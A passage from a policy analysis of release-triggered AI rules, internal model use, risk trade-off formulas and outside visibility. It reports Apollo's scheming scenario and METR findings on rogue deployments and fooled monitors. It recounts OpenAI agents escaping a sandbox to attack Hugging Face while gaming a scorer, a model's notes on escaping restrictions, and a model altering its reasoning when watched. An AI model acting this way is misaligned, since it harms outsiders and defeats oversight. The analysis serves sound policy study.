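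Companies evidently avoid disclosure duties when they give up little by doing so, which makes premise 3 believable in principle. But a company just below a threshold can often stay there with small changes, while a frontier developer that withholds a model gives up its general sales. A closer parallel in AI would be a developer that trains a model with slightly less computing power than the legal threshold. The result for stock-market listings is also a reason not to blame a broad trend on regulation just because some companies avoid it.

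### Whether the gap will widen

As AI does more research, developers may gain more from using a model internally than from selling it. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the leading developer to eventually stop releasing anything close to its best model. He wants the law to require public release before a company may use a model to build its successor, because he thinks commercial incentives will otherwise lead companies to withhold their models.

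He begins by arguing that if models improve faster, the same number of months between internal use and release represents a larger difference in capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently reviewed Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, a three-month lead over the public version represents about the same difference in capability as a six-month lead did a year ago.

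Patel also expects the delay to grow. To release a model, a company has to build safeguards and user interfaces, arrange secure access through cloud providers, and handle legal and public relations work. It has to train the model for tasks that matter to customers but not to its own research, such as designing presentations. All this takes staff and computing power away from building the next model. If new models begin to replace whole categories of office workers, each release could also provoke a public or government reaction that internal use would not.

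In the decision rule, these changes raise *F*, *L* and *v*. Patel thinks *m* will also matter less, because a company could earn more in the long run by being first to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than by selling somewhat better models now. Few of these pressures come from release-triggered rules. If he is right, the gaps between internal and released models will widen even where the law treats release and internal use the same, and removing the rules would not stop it.

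The need for revenue is a reason to doubt this forecast. Yeni Şafak notes that Anthropic gets substantially all its revenue from AI, unlike Google or Meta, and that its quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 45%. Financial Express puts its spending commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and the company needs many more customers to pay for them. It could still afford a pause, since it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi. Financial pressure would probably not prevent Anthropic from withholding one model for a few months, but it makes a permanent retreat from selling frontier models hard to imagine. Google could withhold models for longer because its other businesses bring in money.

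Investors may be less hostile to delay than people often assume. UNN describes them as wanting new models as quickly as possible, but Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced its delays, according to WPXI. The rise doesn't prove that investors welcomed the news, because the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares, according to Tech Trenches.

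Competition is a stronger check on withholding, as long as the leading developers stay close together. Lotz reports Amodei as saying that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If one of them withholds its best model and a rival releases something similar six weeks later, customers can switch, and the first company has protected only a short lead. A company that pulled far ahead could withhold its best model at less risk, so Patel's forecast concerns the leader and not the whole industry.

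A leader could also keep selling an older model. Suppose the new model would earn $1.5 billion a month, but the old one would still earn $1.2 billion if the new one stayed internal. Release would then add only $0.3 billion a month, so a much smaller benefit from internal use would justify withholding the new model. When a rival launches a better product, sales of the old model fall and release becomes worth more. The gap between the company's internal and released models could widen even as it continues to launch products, as long as those products remain competitive.

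Release-triggered rules would then mainly affect when a developer stops releasing its best models. If the value of internal use doubled every year and everything else in the original example stayed the same, that value would take about five months to rise from the break-even point with a one-month delay to the break-even point without the delay, so the rule would make the developer stop about five months earlier.

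## How much risk moves into internal use

There is now fairly strong evidence for premise 4, that internal use carries serious risk of its own. But companies use their models internally before release anyway, so a rule that leads a company to withhold a model makes matters worse only to the extent that withholding adds to that risk.

### What withholding does to each risk

| Risk | Example | Effect of withholding |
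|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | A criminal uses the model to attack a hospital's network | Falls, almost to zero if no outsider has access |
| Insider misuse | An employee uses a version without safeguards for private ends | Remains |
| Theft of the model | A foreign intelligence service copies the weights | Remains and may grow |
| Loss of control | The model pursues aims its developer did not intend and evades correction | Remains and may grow |
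| Unchecked acceleration of AI research | Models improve faster than the company or a government can assess them | Grows |
| Concentration of power | A few people gain abilities that nobody else has | Grows |

Misuse by customers is the only risk on this list that withholding a model clearly reduces. Selective access reduces it less, since someone with harmful intent can gain access to a partner's account.

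Insiders can also do harm with a released model, because the company keeps its own versions of it. Stix and colleagues mentioned that an employee could tamper with the training of the next model so that it stays loyal to that employee. They also expected companies to be tempted to run weaker safeguards internally, since safeguards often make a model less capable and a fault that only staff see harms a company's reputation less. They called this expectation speculative in 2025 because outsiders knew so little about internal use.

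Withholding a model could make theft more or less likely. A foreign state that can't buy access to the model has more reason to steal it. But a release also advertises what the model can do, and fewer thieves will look for a model they don't know about. If someone does steal it, outsiders could misuse it after all, probably without the safeguards that a released version would have had.

### Apollo Research's two threat scenarios

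Stix and colleagues developed the last three risks in the table into two scenarios.

In the first scenario, a company loses control of a model that automates its AI research. The model is scheming, meaning it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the example, the company gives the model the broad task of improving AI research, and the model soon cuts the cost of training to a third. The developers are impressed and give it harder work, more computing power and more autonomy. The model then runs into obstacles, such as ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its goals. Whenever it gets around one and research speeds up, that success reinforces the behaviour.

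After many rounds of this, the model has developed stable goals of gaining resources and avoiding oversight. By then it may be writing much of the code that trains and monitors its successors, so it could sabotage safety research or pass its goals on to them. The company might find it very hard to regain control because copies of the model would be running throughout its business.

The scenario requires the company's monitoring to fail many times in a row. It also relies on instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that almost any ambitious goal gives a system reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. When Stix and colleagues wrote, researchers had seen only incompetent scheming, in controlled experiments.

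Faster progress makes such failures harder to catch. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so that a developer can match last year's performance with a third of the computing power. They then suppose that AI assistance raises the yearly gain to nine times. Efficiency would then triple in six months instead of a year, since the square root of nine is three.

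They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles the speed. At triple the speed, efficiency would improve 27-fold a year, and a year's progress would take four months. A doubling is no longer far-fetched, given METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent progress. However, that estimate measures benchmark scores, not efficiency, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

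In the second scenario, the danger comes from people. A company speeds up its research almost entirely through better software, so outsiders see no unusual purchases of chips or electricity. It gains the equivalent of an enormous workforce that it can copy at will, and it could outcompete other firms in almost any industry before regulators or trade unions could respond. In the extreme version, an executive and a few trusted researchers use the model to take political power, and they might not need the many conspirators that coups have traditionally required.

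Withholding matters much more to the second scenario. A scheming model can corrupt a company's research even while the company sells that model to the public. But a company that sells its best model gives competitors, governments and critics many of the same abilities it has. Release makes the company's advantage smaller and easier to notice, though it doesn't remove it, because the company still has more computing power than most customers, versions without safeguards, and a head start on the next model.

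### What withholding adds to ordinary internal use

Companies used models internally for months before release even when none of these rules existed. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023.

Suppose a company normally uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, but a rule leads it to wait a year. Its staff would use the model all year either way, because they keep using it after release. An employee could therefore misuse the model, or the model could corrupt an experiment, in both cases. Withholding the model changes three other things.

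The company has exclusive use of the model for nine months longer. During that time, outside researchers can't use the model to study its faults or prepare defences.

A company that withholds a model also has more computing power for internal work. If customers would have used 60% of its chips and research the other 40%, withholding could give research two and a half times as much computing power. Research would probably speed up by less than that, because experiments also need good ideas and people to check the results. The company also loses sales that would have paid for more chips. Internal use can also grow quickly without withholding. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to writing internal AI code rose a hundredfold in the first half of 2026, while the company was still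 releasing models.

Finally, fewer outsiders check the model, and the company may skip safeguards that it would have built for a public release and could also have used to protect its own systems.

The risk added by withholding a model is smaller than the total risk from its internal use. If internal use carries a risk of 40 units when the company releases the model and 55 when the company withholds it, withholding adds 15. Rewriting release-triggered rules would not remove the other 40.

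### Weighing external harm against internal harm

A simple calculation shows when a release-triggered rule does more harm than good. Here, *D* is an amount of harm, not the cost of legal duties as before.

- *E* is the expected external harm from releasing an average model without the rule.
- *b* is the amount by which complying with the rule lowers that harm.
- *D* is the internal harm that withholding a model adds.
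- *s* is the share of models that companies withhold because of the rule.

A model that its developer releases in compliance with the rule causes *b* less harm than before. A model that its developer withholds causes no external harm, which removes *E*, but adds *D*. The average change in risk per model is:

−(1 − *s*)*b* + *s*(*D* − *E*)

Suppose *E* is 10, *b* is 3 and *D* is 15. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. If companies withhold 10% of models because of the rule, the 90% they release lower average risk by 2.7 and the 10% they withhold raise it by 0.5. Average risk therefore falls by 2.2, even though each withheld model is more dangerous inside the company than it would have been if released.

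The two effects cancel out when *s* equals *b* / (*b* + *D* − *E*), which is 37.5% here. The rule raises total risk only if it leads companies to withhold more than that share of their models.

| Added internal harm (*D*) | Change in risk if *s* is 10% | Share withheld above which risk rises |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −3.2 | None |
| 15 | −2.2 | 37.5% |
| 40 | +0.3 | About 9% |
| 100 | +6.3 | About 3% |

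If *D* is below *E*, withholding a model lowers total risk. With *D* at 5, each withheld model reduces risk by 5, while a released and compliant model reduces it by only 3. The public would be safer if the rule led companies to withhold more models, though it would also lose any benefits from those models. With *D* at 8, withholding a model still lowers risk, but only by 2, so compliance would be better. The argument that release-triggered rules backfire therefore holds only if *D* is larger than *E* and enough models are withheld.

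The share of models withheld also depends on the rule. A disclosure law might lower external harm by only 0.5 per released model and lead companies to withhold 1% of models. With *E* at 10 and *D* at 15, it would reduce total risk by about 0.4. A stricter rule that lowered external harm by 3 per released model but led companies to withhold 40% of models would raise total risk by 0.2.

The formula treats *E* as if withholding removed it permanently, which overstates the benefit of withholding. If a rival releases a similar model within a year, some of the same misuse happens anyway. If withholding prevents only half of the external harm, a withheld model adds a net 10 instead of 5, and the rule raises total risk once companies withhold more than about 23% of models.

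A profit-seeking company is most likely to withhold a model that is especially valuable for its own research, and such a model is also the most likely to speed up research beyond what anyone can check. The relevant *D* is therefore the one for models that a company might either release or withhold, and it may be well above the average.

The largest uncertainty comes from rare disasters. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a harm of 15,000 gives a *D* of 15, and a one-in-a-hundred chance gives a *D* of 150. Two careful experts could easily differ tenfold on the chance of losing control of a model, and that difference alone could reverse the conclusion about a rule.

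### METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026

The most direct outside evidence about internal use comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which was published on 19 May 2026 and covers February and March. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, including how their staff used those models.

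METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a "minimal rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run on their own without any person's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents couldn't hide a rogue deployment of significant scale if the company actively investigated, or keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

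METR judged what the agents could do using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. The agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They did much worse at tasks that needed strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of an opponent, all of which would help a rogue deployment survive.

The evidence on motive was mixed. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to finish it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. That makes the early part of Apollo's first scenario more believable than the later part, in which the model seeks power for its own sake.

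METR also assessed the companies' monitoring. The most advanced models still worked through hard problems in ordinary written language, so a company can read their reasoning for signs of trouble. Monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But Anthropic did not monitor the researcher's notes the way it would monitor a model's reasoning. If it had, the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately.

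The report is limited evidence for premise 4. It covers four companies, and its main finding concerns rogue agents, so it doesn't show how likely theft or insider misuse is. The word "plausibly" also doesn't specify a probability. METR depended on the companies for access and much of its information. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but several companies have given it access to models and free use of them for its evaluations and research.

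METR's findings cover the total risk from internal use, including the part that would exist even if companies released their models. They show that this total is above zero, but not how large *D* is, because METR did not compare companies that release their models with companies that withhold them. The findings do suggest that *D* was limited in early 2026, because a company that noticed a rogue deployment could still have stopped it, whether or not it had released the model.

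### The Hugging Face incident, July 2026

Two months later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main driver of the Hugging Face incident was a research model that only OpenAI staff could use. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, and some of its agents copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) had already said on 28 July that the research model "was never intended for public release".

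Hugging Face suffered most of the harm. The agents ran code on 41 of its production servers, obtained credentials for its live systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. The company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement.

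The agents also used four accounts on other online services during the incident, and took control of an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. The Next Web reported that inside OpenAI they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data.

No person had told the agents to attack anyone. OpenAI at first believed they were trying to get the test answers. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later found that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could deceive it. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 700 of the 1,200 agents that had been exchanging messages joined the attack. OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood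 to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their investigation did not cover the preceding weeks of training.

OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May, a team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call let the test continue. A new alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, and within a day it found that its own agents were responsible for the attack, which had happened about a week earlier. This fits METR's finding that agents could act without permission but couldn't hide from an active investigation, and it also shows how much damage they can do before an investigation starts.

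The incident is strong evidence that internal use can harm outsiders, as premise 4 requires. It is much weaker evidence about *D*, because the same accident could have happened before an ordinary release. OpenAI runs such tests to learn what its models can do and which safeguards they need when deployed. A company planning to release the research model would have had even more reason to test its hacking ability. A release-triggered rule that requires testing for dangerous abilities could lead to more such tests.

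The behaviour also began before any decision about release could have affected it. During training in May and June, agents were reaching the internet and leaving one another messages. OpenAI found that this training had sometimes rewarded them for exploiting their environment. OpenAI has not indicated that it kept the model internal because of a rule.

The better argument for linking the incident to withholding is about safeguards. OpenAI had switched off protections it uses in its public products so that it could measure the models' full hacking ability. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the company's production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. If companies apply such protections only to models they plan to sell, a withheld model will be more dangerous inside the company than a released one. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took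 part in the attack, so preparing a model for customers did not protect Hugging Face once the safeguards were off.

Withholding a model may also affect whether a company has to report an accident. The Next Web points out that the EU's duty to report serious incidents may not have covered OpenAI's research model. OpenAI might still have had to report Sol's part in the accident if it had placed Sol on the EU market by then. A company whose accident involved only an unreleased model would have a stronger argument for not reporting it.

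The incident also raises the likely value of *E*. A model that can break into a well-known technology company without human direction would be very useful to criminals, so releasing it could have caused much more harm than one failed test. Keeping it internal may have been safer, even though its internal use did damage.

Transformer describes another unreleased OpenAI model that was told to keep its test results private but published them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use, improved its safeguards and gave it back to staff. It did this even though no law required it and it slowed the company's research, so a company can sometimes reduce internal risk without outside pressure. Transformer also cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, about how to escape the company's restrictions.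 This is closer to Apollo's first scenario than the attack on Hugging Face was, because it involves later models.

### How the balance differs between models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misalignment which the company knows about, or which appears only in certain situations, is less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use of a model than through the company's own use. If that is right, withholding a model does little to reduce the danger from misalignment, and nearly all the benefit comes from preventing misuse.

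Whether *D* exceeds *E* then depends on what a model is good at. Suppose a model that excels at hacking has an *E* of 30 and a *D* of 10, so withholding it lowers total risk by 20. If a model that excels at AI research has an *E* of 4 and a *D* of 20, withholding it raises total risk by 16. These numbers are also invented, but the difference is plausible, because criminals have much more use for a hacking tool than for a tool that designs training runs. Real frontier models tend to be good at both, so it is hard to establish whether withholding any one of them would raise or lower total risk.

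For the models of mid-2026, *D* was probably modest. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. The added risk from withholding a model can't exceed the total risk from its internal use, so a low total also limits *D*. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research, so the estimate may not hold for their successors.

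The danger of release has also grown. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at the two companies feared their unreleased models were too unsafe to release. For such a model *E* is very high, and *D* may be high too, since a model that is unsafe for the public may also be unsafe for AI research. But a company that withholds a model because it is dangerous would do so without any rule, so that model doesn't count towards *s*. Its internal risk therefore isn't an argument against release-triggered rules.

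## How much less outsiders can see

According to premise 5, outsiders see less of internal use than of released models. This is clearly true of the public and most independent researchers. It is less true of regulators, who receive some confidential information whether or not a company releases a model. It can be false for an outside evaluator to whom the company gives access.

Outsiders also learn less about internal use from a release than the premise suggests. Once a company sells a model, anyone can test it, but outsiders still can't watch the company's staff use it, read the logs of its research agents or try the versions without safeguards. Withholding a model mainly hides what it can do and how it fails.

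### What each group can learn

The table includes embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

| Observer | Released model | Model shared with selected partners | Purely internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Can use it and read the developer's report on it | Can read the developer's report and anything the partners publish | Depends on leaks, published results and voluntary disclosure |
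| Independent researchers | Can run their own tests on the ordinary product | Can test it only if the developer selects them | Can test it only if the developer invites them |
| Regulators | Can use it, read public reports and demand what the law allows | Much the same, if the sharing triggers legal duties | Mostly confidential summaries and incident reports |
| Embedded evaluators | Can compare the developer's tests and logs with what the public finds | Can see the tests and logs, with less outside evidence to compare | Can see the tests and logs, as far as their agreement allows |
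| Employees | Can see what their job requires | Can see what their job requires | Can see what their job requires, unless the company restricts the model to one team |

Independent researchers can't study even a released model as thoroughly as its developer can. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) notes that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates go straight into industry. Academics often depend on companies for computing power, which she says affects the questions they ask. The US government's own testing centre works through voluntary agreements with developers.

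Selective access gives outsiders some of the benefits of full release. *Beware delaying public deployment* guesses that it misses most of them, because full release does more to show what a model can really do and to make society aware of it. That reasoning is persuasive about public awareness, but a few expert testers may learn more than a million ordinary users about a narrow technical question, such as whether a model can break into a corporate network.

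The public learns about purely internal models piecemeal. In November, more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released. Інше ТВ's *Біда. Розробники ШІ вже не знають, як його контролювати* (2026) relays their claim that such systems had become very hard, and sometimes impossible, to control in internal tests. Inc. Russia points out that outsiders cannot assess these claims while the models' characteristics are secret.

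Published results are easier to check. Інше ТВ mentions that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Other mathematicians can examine a proof without seeing the model that helped produce it, but even a correct proof doesn't help them judge how the model behaves when it can reach a company's servers.

Some employees speak publicly after they leave. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that the company fixes safety problems only once they appear. He worked there for more than three years, so his judgement is worth having. But an account like his depends on someone being willing to give up a job, and readers can't easily verify it.

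Companies also publish some data on internal use. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google and complains that Anthropic has not released data of the same detail and quality. He finds that from June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than expected from benchmark trends. Secrecy about internal use can therefore hide a model's limitations as well as its dangers.

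### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside study of how much internal models speed up a company's research. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published a redacted version on 5 November.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power used in training, historical data on the efficiency of its algorithms, staff surveys and internal documents on research AI had done by itself. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, as thezvi describes in a commentary on the report. The interviews excluded especially sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused a few requests for data.

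Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR compared this to making two years of progress in one. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company had made as much benchmark progress in a year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025.

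METR was less certain about what the scores meant. It estimated overall that progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a true factor of 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with wide uncertainty. METR was much more confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

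Three unreleased models appear in the report under the code names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express, Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October. Anthropic had already disclosed Model 2 in its August risk report and said it had no plans to sell the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The public therefore learned of these models within weeks or months of their training, but could not try them.

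Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's estimate was 1.9 times, and Infobae reports that METR attributed the higher figure to its inclusion of newer models that Anthropic had not launched. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, since 1.7 is well inside METR's interval.

The internal models matter more for what they show about the pace of progress. As thezvi argues, someone looking only at released models could claim that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That claim is hard to defend given the newer internal models, which fit a continuing acceleration. A government planning from public models alone might therefore have expected progress to return to its old rate.

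Anthropic's staff reported even larger effects in informal polls. Users of the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had estimated for Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. An outsider who saw only leaked polls could easily have drawn a much more dramatic conclusion.

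The benchmark estimate has weaknesses too. It relies on tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. METR also gave reasons why it might have underestimated the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates had risen further very recently.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and say when they depended on removed material. METR explained these terms in a statement, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German.

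In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing exactly what drove the acceleration risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

METR objects that the public now has to rely on METR's judgement far more than it should on a question this important. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. That makes the loss worse, because other experts might have interpreted the same data differently.

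McCandlish's reasons are strongest for descriptions of training methods, which a competitor could copy. They are weaker for estimates of speed alone, which help a competitor much less than an explanation of how Anthropic achieved that speed. ETV Bharat reports that the redactions also limited what METR could say about its more detailed estimates of acceleration. Anthropic removed the analysis of possible shortages of data, computing power or new ideas that could slow progress. Outsiders would need that analysis to judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

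Evaluators don't always face such heavy redaction. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the four companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

Officials could read the full report even if the public can't. In his commentary, thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would address much of the concern about helping competitors if Congress kept the report confidential. It would also let someone other than METR and Anthropic examine the evidence.

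### Measuring the internal-external gap

The internal-external gap depends on how fast models improve and how long the public waits for them. At a steady rate of progress:

gap in index points = points gained per year × time lag in years

The time lag is how long the public waits for a model as capable as the one staff already have. If models improve by 15 points a year, a four-month lag produces a gap of 5 points (15 × 4/12), which doubles to 10 if they improve by 30 points a year.

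| Rate of progress | Two-month lag | Four-month lag | Eight-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 2.5 points | 5 points | 10 points |
| 30 points a year | 5 points | 10 points | 20 points |

The gap can therefore grow even if the lag stays the same, as Patel argued.

The lower rate is close to what outsiders can observe. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its Capabilities Index since September 2024. Epoch dates models by their release, so an acceleration inside a company would appear in its data only after a delay.

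The formula is approximate because progress comes in jumps. Openly available models lag the best closed ones by four months, which at 14 points a year works out to a gap of just under 5 points, but Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8. A model only a few months behind can still be one large jump behind in capability.

Claude Mythos Preview shows how quickly such a gap can open inside a company. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post, gives approximate scores taken from a graph that Anthropic published: 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview 19 days later. If that version was about as capable as the final one, it was about 8 points ahead of Opus 4.6. At the earlier rate, a gain of 8 points took about six months.

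The gap that the formula gives depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress. The public waited about fifteen weeks for a Mythos-class model, Fable 5. If progress had continued at Anthropic's earlier rate of 15.5 points a year, the gap would have been about 4.5 points. Anthropic also estimated a faster rate of 28.8 points a year since Opus 4.5, which gives a gap of about 8 points. Starting the faster period at Opus 4.6 instead raises the rate to 67.4 and the gap to about 19 points, but that estimate is based on little more than the jump to Mythos Preview.

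The 8 points on Anthropic's graph are not equivalent to the 8 points in Epoch AI's comparison. Both indexes use item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so that models that took different tests can be placed on one scale. The choice of tests affects a model's position on that scale.

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's software and added its own tests. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes about the organisation, Anthropic's version uses about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal tests to the public ones, so a score of 161 on one index isn't equivalent to 161 on the other. Subtracting a public model's Epoch score from an internal model's Anthropic score therefore wouldn't measure the gap between them.

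Outsiders can also check Epoch AI's index more thoroughly than Anthropic's. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only their most flattering results, and compensates by running tests itself and using independent leaderboards. Outsiders can't rerun Anthropic's internal tests without Anthropic's help. Anthropic's index is still the better guide to an unreleased model, because Epoch AI can't score a model if it can't run it and nobody has published results for it.

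### What an internal-use risk report should contain

A developer can also inform outsiders through a written report on the risks of internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes one standard format for the reports that California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice call for. It recommends that a developer write a report whenever it gives staff a substantially more capable or riskier model. The report should describe the safeguards and the remaining risks, and argue why the model is safe to use inside the company. It can usually focus on the most capable or riskiest internal model.

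The guide organises the evidence around two threat vectors, or routes by which harm can arise. One is insider threats, such as an employee misusing the model. For each vector, the developer reports indicators of three risk factors. Harm requires all three, so the developer can argue that a model is safe by showing that one is absent.

Suppose a company wants to let a new model run experiments overnight. A useful report would give the model's results on tests of hacking and deception, list the systems it can reach, describe how the company monitors it, and state how often the monitors missed bad behaviour in trials. If the company argues that the model can't reach the internet, the report should include evidence that a model that capable can't get past the barrier. A statement that the model runs in isolation would not, on its own, have warned anyone about the Hugging Face incident.

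Maheshwari and colleagues wrote the guide mainly for developers' own safety teams, and secondly for regulators and auditors. They recommend that developers report most indicators of insider threats to regulators in confidence instead of including them in a public summary. This is reasonable, because a published list of weaknesses in staff controls would help a thief. But confidentiality leaves the public unable to judge one of the two routes to harm.

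A company can publish a risk report with no visible redactions but withhold the underlying evidence, which leaves readers unable to check the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined a part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that relied substantially on evidence Anthropic did not publish, including its internal research tests and a staff survey.

METR had seen some of the unpublished evidence and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR said the survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse to reveal much about the overall level of risk. Anthropic's argument also didn't account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. An ordinary reader could have noticed that gap but would have found it harder to judge the survey.

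Anthropic's August report had a similar problem. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR read the public and private versions along with other unpublished data, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall, according to ETV Bharat.

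METR's figure of about two doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's statement, because they measure different things. METR compared the growth of capabilities in October with growth in an earlier period, while Anthropic compared its research in mid-July with the same work done without AI. The verdict on the August report is better evidence that readers of the public version had too low an impression.

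### When the developer itself learns late

Outsiders sometimes lack information because the developer doesn't have it either. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers, automatic filters that block requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web reports that the filters did not cover contractors' chats with the models until April 2026, after 133 million such chats. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the risk report, adds that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier.

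Anthropic disclosed the gap on 14 August, about fifteen months after it opened. The company was selling models with these safeguards throughout that time, but customers could not see whether the filters also covered contractors. Releasing a model lets outsiders test it, but does not show them the rest of the company's operations.

OpenAI took about a week to establish that its own agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Its models also compromised IT systems controlled by the Australian and Canadian governments, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. In cases like these, the victim may have the first evidence of an internal model's behaviour, but without the developer's logs it may not know that an AI model was involved or whose it was.

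According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has since extended its monitoring to all internal uses in which a model has access to tools, and it regularly has its strongest models try to escape their restrictions. This should shorten the time to discovery. However, Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests of evading oversight, because Astra sometimes recognised that it was being watched and changed its explanations.

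A legal deadline for reporting an incident helps little if the company takes months to discover it. Imogen Stead of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, wants much faster reporting based on continuous monitoring, with real-time data for governments as well as developers, according to Antena 3's *Coșmarul AI-ului scăpat de sub control*. A government with such data might notice something the developer had missed, but it would also hold many secrets that other states would want to steal.

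### What deep access reveals that release does not

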